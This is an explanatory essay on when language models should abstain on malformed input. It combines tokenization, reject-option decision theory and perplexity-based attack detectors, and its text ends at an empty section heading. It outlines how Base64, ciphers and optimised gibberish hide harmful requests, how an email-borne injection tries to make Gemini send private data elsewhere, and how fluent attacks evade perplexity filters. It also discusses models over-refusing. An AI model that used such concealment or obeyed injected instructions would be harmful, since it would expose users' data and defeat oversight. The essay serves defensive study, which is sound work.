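# Should language models abstain when their input looks adversarially malformed?

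## Malformed text and what a model can do with it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. Most of what people send to one is ordinary writing, but some contains misspelled words, scanning errors such as a zero in place of an O, or blocks of encoded data pasted in by a programmer. Malformed input is text whose characters depart strongly from ordinary writing, whether by accident or by design. Attackers also use such text to get a model to do things that its developer trained it not to do. A model can answer malformed input or abstain, which means that it gives no substantive answer. Developers therefore have to decide when strange characters are a good enough reason to abstain.

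Take a harmless question and some of the forms in which it might arrive:

| Form | What arrives | Who might send it innocently |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | What is the capital of France? | Anyone |
| Typos | What is thr capitsl of Frande? | Someone in a hurry, on a phone |
| Shuffled letters | Waht is the cpaital of Farnce? | A dyslexic writer, or a very fast typist |
| Look-alike letters | What is the cаpitаl of Frаnce? (three of the a's are Cyrillic) | Someone who switches between a Russian and an English keyboard |
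| Invisible characters | What is the cap·ital of France? (the dot stands for a character of no width) | Someone who copies text from a web page or a PDF |
| Base64 | V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/ | A programmer pasting from a log |
| Meaningless characters added | What is the capital of France? zq}} vlorp ;;81 tek~ | Someone whose paste picked up the end of a damaged file |

Base64 is a standard way of writing any data with 64 common characters, so that systems built for plain text can carry it.

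Real users produce most malformed text. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test from very simple questions, such as the capital of France, and had native speakers of five languages write the variations that people actually type. They trace look-alike and invisible characters to copying between systems, encoding errors and malicious input, but the cause cannot be identified from the characters alone. Some of the variations are not mistakes. Farsi writers use certain invisible characters to control how letters join, and a Turkish speaker at an English keyboard will write "s" for "ş" because the key is missing.

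### Tokens, and why one letter matters

A person sees "capitsl" as a familiar word with one wrong letter, but a model reads text that a program called a tokenizer has cut into tokens, chunks of characters treated as single units. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the standard method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters (in practice, single bytes) and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large body of training text into a new token. In the book's toy example, the string A B D C A B E C A B first yields the token AB and then the token CAB. After tens of thousands of merges, most English words have their own token.

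When new text arrives, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, regardless of how often each pair occurs in that text. A misspelled word therefore usually breaks into several fragments, because some merge needed to build its single token no longer applies. Altıntaş and colleagues show this with "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". GPT-2's tokenizer has one token for the correct word but splits the typo into "doct" and "ro", while Llama-3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". ByT5, which works byte by byte, has the same six pieces for both spellings, with two of them swapped.

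Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect across five families of tokenizer. Replacing one character disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting a word. At a damage rate of 10%, one altered character changed about 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7. Deleting a word still loses more meaning. For an equal disturbance in tokens, editing a word moved the model's internal representation of the text about three times as far as editing a character. The disturbance in tokens is therefore only a rough guide to how much meaning has been lost. Well-formed text can also break into many tokens. Jurafsky and Martin show a 16-word Spanish recipe sentence that becomes 33 tokens, while its 14-word English translation needs 18, because English dominates the text from which tokenizers learn.

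Broken-up words are a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tuned on and those it now receives. The token for "doctor" appears in a great many training sentences, but the sequence "do", "ct", "ro" appears in very few. What counts as a shift depends on the training text, not on a standard of correct writing. A tokenizer trained on web pages full of "teh" may well have a token for "teh". Pinyin, which is Chinese in Latin letters, is part of daily life for its writers but rare in training data. When Altıntaş and colleagues put their Chinese questions into toneless Pinyin, accuracy fell by 60% on average relative to the original. They trained their fourteen models for the comparison, and the models are small, at about a billion parameters each. The shift can also affect parts of a system outside the model, such as a filter or a threshold tuned on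 clean text.

Edit distance measures damage to the characters themselves as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, turning "intention" into "execution" takes five edits. Turning "doctor" into "doctro" takes two, or one if swapping adjacent characters also counts as a single edit.

Edit distance reveals little about meaning, though. The Cyrillic version of the France question is three substitutions away from the clean one and looks identical on screen. The Base64 version shares almost no characters with the clean one in the same order, yet anyone with a decoder can recover every letter. A single edit can also change the correct answer. Nguyen and Chen (2023), in *FiRo*, give the pair "Tom testified against John. Tom refused to turn on his friend", which is a contradiction. Changing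 the second "Tom" to "Tim" arguably removes the contradiction, although both versions are correct English.

### Misreading and concealment

A designer might want a model to abstain on malformed text for either of two reasons, which people often conflate. The model may misread the text and answer wrongly. The odd form may also hide a request that the model should refuse, so that neither its safety training nor any filter around it catches the request.

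Models can misread malformed text even when the request is harmless. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one small typing error in each of a tenth of the words in harmless questions from four standard tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the open model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% correct to 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding fillers such as "um" left it at 84.0%, so extra length was not the cause. Averaged over the four tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with neighbouring-key errors, and its reasoning mode fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

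The direction of this effect is clearer than its size. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same maths problems, at the same rate of damage, swapping letters lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0% in the paper's main comparison, but only from 69.4% to 68.2% in a smaller control experiment. Damaged numbers dominate the maths failures, which the paper attributes to the model being unable to recover them from the rest of the problem. For example, a reader can work out that "capitsl" should be "capital", but cannot tell from context whether a farmer had 16 eggs or 61.

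Concealment, by contrast, depends on the model reading well, because a dangerous request in code achieves nothing for the attacker unless the model decodes it correctly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists ciphers among the known ways around safety training. As models get better at reading damaged and encoded text, the worry about misreading should shrink, while the worry about concealment may grow. Optimised gibberish at the end of a message also belongs in this category, although strictly it hides nothing, since the request is in plain words. The attacker has searched for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply.

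Concerns about misreading and concealment can arise separately. A scanned invoice on which a 1 may be a 7 raises only concerns about misreading, while a dangerous request in flawless Base64 raises only concerns about concealment. The France question with a couple of typos hardly raises either, and half-legible text that seems to be about explosives raises both.

The April 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, lists similar causes separately within one category of risk (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant may pursue the wrong objective because it misunderstands the task, as when a user asks it to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files. Or a third party may mislead it, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website. The distinction matters because asking the sender what they meant will clear up most misreadings but does little about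 concealment, since an attacker can confirm the request.

### Between answering and declining

A model, or the system around it, has more than two options:

- It can answer as though the text were clean. For a question with a few obvious typos this is plainly right.
- It can answer and state the interpretation it used: "Taking this as a question about the capital of France: Paris."
- It can repair the text, which means recovering the intended wording before it answers. For Base64 that is decoding; for stray invisible characters, deleting them.
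- It can ask the sender. This is a kind of repair as well, with the sender doing the work.
- It can pass the text to a person or to another system, such as a better scanner.
- It can decline. The word "refuse" is best kept for cases where the reason is that the request is harmful.

A model can state its interpretation of malformed text in a few words, which lets the sender quickly catch a misreading. This doesn't help when the output goes to another program, because nobody reads the caveat. The caveat can also reduce trust somewhat. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in a system and made them less willing to accept its answers.

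Repair can fail silently. Nguyen and Chen show an earlier repair method changing "host" to "heart" in text about a television quiz host, and "minor heart attack" to "mother heart attack". A model that answers the repaired text without showing it may answer a question the user didn't ask. Language models can also attempt the repair themselves, and *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) examines the hypothesis that they write out a clean version of a problem before solving it.

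Asking for clarification takes an extra turn, and is impossible when a batch of ten thousand scanned forms runs overnight. In conversation it is often the obvious choice. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among OpenAI's guidelines. Declining rules out a wrong answer, but an honest sender gets nothing from it and may not learn what to fix. Wen and colleagues argue that a model that abstains should not end the conversation, and should ask for more information where that would help. On that view, "I can't make out the second number, could you retype it?" is a much better abstention than "I can't help with that."

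### Where malformed text fits in the survey's framework

Wen and colleagues divide the decision to abstain into three judgements. One concerns the query: is it ambiguous, incomplete, or beyond what anybody could know? Another concerns the model's knowledge: is this particular model likely to get the answer right? The last concerns human values: would an answer compromise safety, privacy, fairness or something else of that kind? (The survey uses "refusal" for abstention on any of these grounds.)

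They also write this as a rule. For an input $x$ and a candidate answer $y$, let $a(x)$ be how answerable the query is, $c(x,y)$ the model's confidence in its answer, and $h$ the agreement with human values, which a designer can score on the input alone or on input and answer together. Each lies between 0 and 1. The level of abstention $r$ is then

$$
r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any of } a, c, h \text{ is } 0\\ 0 & \text{if all of them are } 1\\ M(a,c,h) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
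$$

The system withholds the answer at $r=1$ and gives it at $r=0$. Values in between mean partial abstention, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". The designer chooses $M$, which might be a weighted average, a logical rule or a set of thresholds.

This scheme doesn't treat malformed input separately, and doesn't really need to, because such input can lower any of the three scores. A sum with a missing digit lowers $a$, since no reader could recover the digit. Shuffled text that is easy for a person to read but not for this model should lower $c$. Base64 that decodes to a dangerous request should lower $h$, even if the other two scores are 1. The France question in Base64 should score 1 on all three if the model can decode it, and the model should answer it.

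The choice of $M$ matters more than the formula suggests, because abstention is automatic only when a score is exactly 0, and real classifiers seldom produce that. Suppose $a$ and $c$ are both 1 and $h$ is 0.1, for a request that is very probably harmful. If $M$ averages the three shortfalls from 1, the abstention level is 0.3, which amounts to a mild caveat. If $M$ takes the largest shortfall, the level is 0.9. Averaging is clearly wrong for concealed requests, because a harmful question written in code gets a lower abstention level if it is clear and answerable.

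It also matters what $h$ examines. The raw characters of a Base64 string don't show whether its content is good or bad, so the designer needs to score the decoded text. The survey classifies perplexity-based detectors under human values because their builders meant them to catch malicious queries, but perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If a designer feeds such a detector's output straight into $h$, a badly scanned recipe lowers the same score as a request for a weapon, and the model may refuse the recipe as harmful when it was only illegible.

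## When declining costs less than answering

In Wen and colleagues' rule, the designer decides how to combine the three scores into a level of abstention. A less arbitrary approach is to specify how bad a wrong answer is and how bad it is to give none. The point at which the model should decline then follows by arithmetic. The argument goes back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that recognise characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) relates the error rate of an optimal system to the share of inputs it rejects. Researchers call the freedom to give no answer, at a stated penalty, the reject option.

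### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs $W$, declining costs $D$ and a right answer costs nothing. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer to this particular input would be wrong. Answering costs $W$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is $pW$. Declining costs $D$ in every case. The model should therefore decline when

$$
pW > D, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{D}{W}.
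$$

If answering and declining have equal expected harm, either choice will do. Only the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the harm from an unanswered question matters, so the designer just has to say how many unanswered questions are as bad as one wrong answer.

Applying this to each input separately also gives the lowest total cost, because declining one message doesn't change the cost of answering another. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, states the result for any measure of loss, so some errors can be worse than others. The designer replaces $pW$ with the expected loss from the answer. For a smudged recipe, reading "200 g" of salt as "220 g" might be a very small loss, and reading it as "2000 g" a large one.

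The usual textbook version concerns a classifier, a program that picks one label from a fixed list. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, set the cost of a wrong label at 1 and the cost of rejecting at $c$. This $c$ is the ratio $D/W$, and Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, obtain it by the same division. Write $\eta_y(x)$ for the probability that $y$ is the right label for input $x$. The classifier's best guess is the label with the highest probability, and the chance that this guess is wrong is 1 minus that probability. The classifier should therefore decline when

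$$
\max_y \eta_y(x) \le 1 - c.
$$

At $c = 0.2$, the model answers only if its top label's probability is above 80%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues assume that $c$ is below 0.5. With only two labels, a higher $c$ would make the reject option useless, because the likelier label always has a probability of at least 50%.

A language model writes free text instead of choosing from a list. The first form of the rule still applies, with $p$ as the chance that the whole answer is wrong, but that chance is much harder to estimate.

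### A clean question and a garbled one

Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as none, so $W = 10$ and $D = 1$. (The figures in this example are invented.) The threshold is a 10% chance of error. If the model has a 4% chance of getting a clean question wrong, answering has an expected loss of 0.4, so the model should answer. If a garbled version of the question raises the chance of error to 12%, the expected loss rises to 1.2, and the model should decline. If a wrong answer were half as bad, with $W = 5$, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the model should answer both versions.

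The model may also be able to ask what the sender meant. Suppose asking costs 0.3 in time and annoyance, and a 2% chance of error remains after the reply. The expected cost of asking is then $0.3 + 0.02W$.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer | Decline | Ask, then answer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (4% error) | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | Answer |
| Garbled (12% error) | 10 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | Ask |
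| Clean (4% error) | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| Garbled (12% error) | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | Ask |

Asking is the best response to the garbled question in both cases, including the one in which the model should answer if it cannot ask. For the clean question, asking wastes the sender's time. When the question is garbled, asking is better than answering once $W$ exceeds 3, and better than declining until $W$ reaches 35. Without the option to ask, the model should start declining at a $W$ of about 8.3. A designer who compares only answering with declining will therefore make the model decline far too often, at least where somebody is there to reply.

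### Why strangeness is only evidence

Chow's rule has no term for how odd the input looks. If a model decodes Base64 reliably, it may have a 1% chance of error on the France question in Base64, and it should answer. It should decline a correctly typed question about an obscure goalkeeper's birthday if its chance of error is 60%. Odd characters matter to the rule when they make an error more likely. They may also be evidence of misuse, which needs a separate term.

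*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as declining when the right label is unclear, and novelty rejection as declining on inputs for which the system had little or no training data. Malformed text is often novel without being ambiguous. For example, "Waht is the cpaital of Farnce?" has only one sensible reading, even if its tokens are rare.

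Rejecting novel inputs makes sense if some inputs come from outside the system's task and accepting them carries its own penalty. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the optimal rule for this case. The system adds the expected loss from an error to a term that grows with the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the input is among outside inputs than among ordinary ones), and declines if the sum is too high. If there are no outside inputs, this reduces to the standard rule, Chow's rule. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also recovers Chow's rule when outside inputs have no weight in the loss.

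The optimal rule therefore depends on how strange an input is only if accepting the wrong kind of input carries a penalty. Accepting a misspelled question about France carries no obvious penalty, because the question is still about France. The penalty is easier to see when the sender has bad intentions.

### Adding the risk of misuse

Let $q$ be the chance that the sender is hostile, and $H$ the harm that an answer would enable, beyond what the sender could have done anyway. The model should then decline when

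$$
pW + qH > D.
$$

Strictly, $D$ applies only to honest senders, but this makes almost no difference while $q$ is small. Unlike an average of scores, this sum can't dilute a grave danger, because $H$ can be as large as the harm warrants. Suppose that one sender in a thousand is hostile and that $H$ is 1,000. Misuse then adds 1 to the cost of answering. At $W = 10$, the clean question now costs 1.4 to answer, so the model should decline it. Asking no longer helps with the garbled question either. A hostile sender will confirm the request, so the misuse term raises the cost of asking from 0.5 to 1.5.

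Unusual form can raise $q$. By Bayes' rule,

$$
\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(\text{form} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{form} \mid \text{honest})},
$$

where $\pi$ is the share of hostile senders before anyone looks at the form. If one sender in 10,000 is hostile, and hostile senders use Base64 fifty times as often as honest ones, then about one Base64 message in 200 comes from a hostile sender. Base64 is strong evidence here, and yet 199 of the 200 senders are innocent.

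Could a system stop there and judge the risk from the form alone? Before it has decoded the text it may have no choice. After decoding, it also knows what the message asks for, and in most cases this matters far more:

- If the text asks for the capital of France, $H$ is practically zero. The sender's intentions hardly matter, because a hostile sender learns only that the capital is Paris (and that the model can read Base64).
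- If the text asks for help with a weapon capable of mass killing, $H$ is so large that the model should refuse at almost any value of $q$. It should refuse the same request in plain English.
- Some requests are in between. Most people who ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas want to avoid an accident, and a worried parent has little reason to encode the question. Suppose $H$ is 50 and $q$ is 0.1% for the plain version. Misuse then adds only 0.05 to the cost of answering. If encoding is fifty times as common among hostile askers, $q$ rises to nearly 5% and the added cost to about 2.4, which is enough to make declining the cheapest choice.

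The form of a borderline request can therefore change whether the model answers, but it can't replace a judgement of the content. The factor of fifty is also specific to one setting, and may be close to 1 on a service where programmers routinely paste encoded logs.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies this kind of reasoning to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, where unsafe means that it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone with no authority to give it. The robot's software estimates the probability of each condition and takes the action with the lowest expected cost, using these costs:

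| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2 because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that an instruction is clear. If the other 10% is the chance that it is ambiguous, executing costs 0.5 on average and asking costs 0.9, so the robot should act. If the other 10% is the chance that it is unsafe, executing costs 2 and asking costs 1.1, so the robot should ask. In the second case, the robot should act without asking only if it is at least 18/19 (about 95%) sure that the instruction is clear. A single score for how doubtful an instruction looks would treat both cases the same way.

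Derner tested the method on the text-level decisions of three small language models. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for directly prompted models and an agent with no safeguard. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. In new robot settings, its cost was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons, though never significantly higher, and it needed eleven model outputs for each decision where the alternatives needed one. Derner was not testing damaged text, so the results support using explicit costs more than any particular threshold for garbled input.

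### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule concerns one message at a time. To describe a system's performance over many messages, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define two quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on the inputs it answers, which is simply their error rate if every error counts as 1. Let $f(x)$ be the system's answer to input $x$ and $Y$ the right one, and let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it declines. With $\ell$ for the loss,

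$$
\text{coverage} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}.
$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, 900 are clean questions with a 4% chance of error and 100 are garbled ones with a 12% chance. A system that answers all of them makes 48 errors on average, a selective risk of 4.8% at full coverage. If it declines the garbled ones, coverage falls to 90% and selective risk to 4%.

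Whether that is an improvement depends on $W$ and $D$. At $W = 10$ and $D = 1$, the total cost falls from 480 to 460. At $W = 5$ and the same $D$, it rises from 240 to 280, even though selective risk falls by the same amount. An evaluation that reports only the accuracy of the answers a system gives will therefore favour systems that decline too often.

Moving the threshold from lenient to strict traces a curve of selective risk against coverage. The curve runs from full coverage, where the system has its ordinary error rate, to the highest coverage it can reach with no errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that this error-free coverage can be zero. Even with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, a learner can guarantee zero error on some input distributions only by rejecting everything.

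A designer who can't assign values to $W$ and $D$ may prefer to choose a point on the curve directly. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a version of the problem in which the designer limits selective risk and seeks the highest coverage within that limit. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an error limit of 2% as an example. The designer then doesn't have to state $W$ and $D$, but any limit still implies some rate of exchange between unanswered questions and wrong answers. Selective risk and coverage are also averages over a particular mix of inputs, so a curve measured on clean messages is weak evidence about garbled ones.

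The error rate a system would have if it answered everything limits how often it should decline. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, show for two classes that the share of rejected inputs, multiplied by the threshold on the chance of error, can't exceed that error rate. This is because every rejected input has at least the threshold chance of error, which is true for any number of classes. In the example of 1,000 messages, the threshold is 10% and the error rate from answering everything is 4.8%, so a system that applies the rule correctly declines at most 48% of messages. A system with those figures that declined 60% would have to be overestimating its chance of error on many of them.

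### Different people, different costs

$D$ varies by user. Someone who made a typo on a phone can retype the question in five seconds. A person who can't see what is wrong with the text may be unable to get an answer, and a dyslexic writer may be rejected many times a day. For a batch of scanned forms, $D$ might be what a clerk is paid to check the doubtful ones. If $W$ is 10, the model should decline the garbled question with a 12% chance of error when $D$ is 1, but answer it when $D$ is 2.

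This is easy to handle mathematically. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost $c(x)$ that can differ for every input, so the classifier declines when its top probability is at most $1 - c(x)$. Finding the right $c(x)$ for each input is the hard part. $W$ also varies, since misreading a digit may matter more in a drug dose than in a quiz question. *UtilityBench* (2026) notes that earlier work leaves open how to evaluate decisions to answer or refuse when the consequences vary in this way.

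Somebody also has to choose the figures, and Derner describes those in the robot study as a preference, not an estimate. A developer who gets blamed for wrong answers but seldom hears from people who got no answer is likely to set $D$ too low. A model using that value can follow Chow's rule perfectly and still decline too often.

### When the chance of error is misjudged

The rule also needs an estimate of $p$ that falls on the right side of the threshold, even if it isn't exact. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that at $c = 0.2$ it makes no difference whether the top label has a probability of 88% or 96%, because the classifier should answer in both cases. Wrong decisions near the threshold also do little harm. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) calculates the utility lost through a wrong decision as proportional to the distance between confidence and the threshold.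 In the notation used here, the loss is $|pW - D|$. Answering the garbled question at $W = 10$, when declining was better, adds only 0.2 to the expected loss. But if the model puts its chance of error at 5% when it is really 50%, answering has an expected loss of 5, compared with 1 for declining.

If a model is overconfident by a consistent amount, the designer can compensate with a stricter threshold, but this fails when the model's confidence estimates rank inputs in the wrong order. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show this with two overlapping classes. Their hypothetical classifier overestimates the probability of one class in the region of overlap and underestimates that of the other, so it accepts some inputs that it should reject and rejects some that it should accept. Raising the threshold reduces the first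 kind of error but increases the second, and lowering it does the reverse, so no single threshold gives the right decisions.

The same thing could happen with malformed text. Suppose a model estimates its chance of error at 6% for scanned sums and 15% for Base64, when the true figures are 12% and 3%. If it should decline whenever the true chance of error is above 10%, it should decline the sums and answer the Base64. But any single cutoff on its estimates that lets it answer the Base64 also lets it answer the sums.

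Fumera and colleagues propose a separate rejection threshold for each class. They tested this with two classifiers that sorted 10,944 pixels from remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell, England, into five types of land, such as potatoes, carrots and bare soil. At the same rate of rejection, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one. However, they set the thresholds on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust. For malformed text, the equivalent would be a threshold for each kind of damage, and the designer would need enough labelled examples of each kind to set it.

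One way to measure confidence is to sample ten answers and count how many agree. This estimate is coarse because the vote is often unanimous, and every unanimous vote gets the same probability. If that probability falls just below the threshold, the system never acts. In Derner's tests, a gate that relied on the vote alone never executed a clear instruction for two of the six model configurations.

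### Telling the model the costs

A developer could state the payoffs in the prompt and let the model apply the rule itself. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested a proposal of this kind by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. Setting $t = 0.9$ corresponds to the 10% threshold above.

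Moon gave short factual questions to twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of $t = 0.75$, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so abstention depended on the wording and hardly at all on the threshold. The threshold had little effect even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so poor estimates of their own accuracy do not fully explain the result.

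These are small models, and Moon reports that four frontier models in the original study did abstain more as $t$ rose. At $t = 0.75$ and $t = 0.9$, however, all four scored worse than a system that always abstains. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found that language models can also abstain too often, declining some questions when a wrong answer carried no penalty and even a random guess had a positive expected score.

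Alternatively, ordinary code outside the model can apply the threshold by comparing an estimate of $p$ with $D/W$. A stricter threshold then can't lead to more answers, a guarantee that Moon's models lacked on their own. But the code still depends on the estimate. When Moon calibrated an estimate on one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, at $t = 0.75$, this method scored lower than simply instructing the model to answer or abstain. Both collections consist of ordinary, well-formed questions.

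## How malformed text is detected and how often ordinary text is flagged

A system needs a detector to use odd characters as evidence of an attack. The detector's value depends as much on its false alarms, the legitimate inputs it flags as malformed or hostile, as on the attacks it catches. Most detectors measure how improbable the text is under a language model, how many tokens it breaks into, or which characters it contains.

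### Perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how badly those probabilities predicted the tokens that actually came. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, define it for a text $x$ of $n$ tokens as

$$
\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),
$$

where $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given the tokens before it. Multiplying the $n$ probabilities together, taking the $n$th root and dividing 1 by the result gives the same number.

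Suppose a short sentence has four tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If a typo breaks the last word into three tokens, with probabilities of 1/1,024, 1/32 and 1/16, the sentence has six tokens. The product of their probabilities is about 1 in 17 million, and the perplexity is 16. The typo quadruples the perplexity, although a reader would still understand the sentence.

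The simplest filter calculates the perplexity of the whole prompt and flags the prompt if the result is above a threshold. However, a short stretch of gibberish in a long ordinary message may not raise the result enough to be flagged. If 40 tokens with a perplexity of 10 come before 10 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 40. A windowed filter divides the prompt into short chunks and flags it if any chunk is above the threshold, so it would catch the last ten tokens. But it also has more chances to flag ordinary text by mistake. A message of 500 tokens contains fifty chunks of ten, and a single part number or foreign name may be enough to push one chunk above the threshold.

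In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both filters on harmful requests followed by 20 tokens of optimised gibberish. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. By design, the filters therefore let all of the AdvBench requests through, leaving the model's safety training to handle them. Both filters caught nearly all the gibberish, and at most 1% of the attacks on any of five open models got past the whole-prompt filter.

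Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for testing assistants. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged about 6% of them and the windowed filter about 9%. The rate varied with the model that supplied the probabilities. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of prompts with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues judged that dropping one in ten harmless queries "would be untenable", and suggested treating flagged prompts in some other way, such as paraphrasing them, instead of discarding them.

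Some of these false alarms may occur because the threshold came from AdvBench, a set of short commands that resemble one another, while people ask assistants for much more varied things. A higher threshold would flag fewer ordinary prompts and might miss little of this kind of gibberish. Pratap and colleagues cite Alon and Kamfonas, who found that nearly 90% of such strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Alon and Kamfonas also reduced false alarms by training a classifier on perplexity and length together.

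### Attacks that read normally

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of a different kind of attack. The user asks Gemini to summarise an email in which a stranger has written instructions to send the user's private data elsewhere. The perplexity filter examined only the email. With a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary emails, it caught 75% of the unreadable attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the attacks from two methods that write in natural language. On the later Gemini 2.0, again with 1% false alarms, the most effective attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

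Window size affected the results. With windows of 20 tokens, the filter caught 81% of unreadable attacks without flagging any ordinary emails, and about 90% when it flagged 1% of those emails. Shi and colleagues warn that one threshold or window size may not suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. They measured false alarms on emails, so the rate could be much higher for a programmer who pastes in an error log. Attackers also adapt once they know what a filter measures.

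In 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 100 hostile prompts written in fluent language, such as role-play and invented scenarios. Perplexity never exceeded the threshold in 3,000 results across six open models and five thresholds, and the models complied with the request in 346 of them. Pratap and colleagues regard this as a failure of deployment, not design, because the filter's inventors intended it for statistically unusual text. That seems fair, since a fluent attack isn't malformed. The danger is that a developer relies on such a filter to stop hostile prompts in general.

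Some attacks fall between gibberish and ordinary prose because the attacker has optimised a string of characters both to be effective and to read smoothly. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 optimised attacks of five kinds, most of them from methods that aim for fluent text. They compared these with 1,012 ordinary prompts, half from a multilingual question set, chosen to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

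After the matching, whole-prompt perplexity scored 0.46 to 0.51 across six open models. The best windowed filter for each model scored 0.77 to 0.91. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's own detector scored 0.82 to 0.91, which was higher than the best windowed filter on four models, the same on one and lower on one.

Their detector measures how uncertain the model is about the next token at each point in the prompt. It takes the normal level from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the model, and turns the uncertainty at token $t$ into a score $Z_t$ that is positive when uncertainty is above normal. It then keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero,

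$$
W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t),
$$

and flags the prompt when the total reaches a threshold. Scores of 3, −2, −1.5 and 0 give totals of 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the effect of one odd word soon disappears. Ten tokens in a row with a score of 1 raise the total to 10. The accumulation explains most of the improvement: on Llama-2-7B, keeping a running total of ordinary surprise (the quantity behind perplexity) worked even better, with a score of 0.92 against 0.88. Both versions need the model's token probabilities, which a company that rents access to somebody else's model may be unable to see.

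### Characters per token

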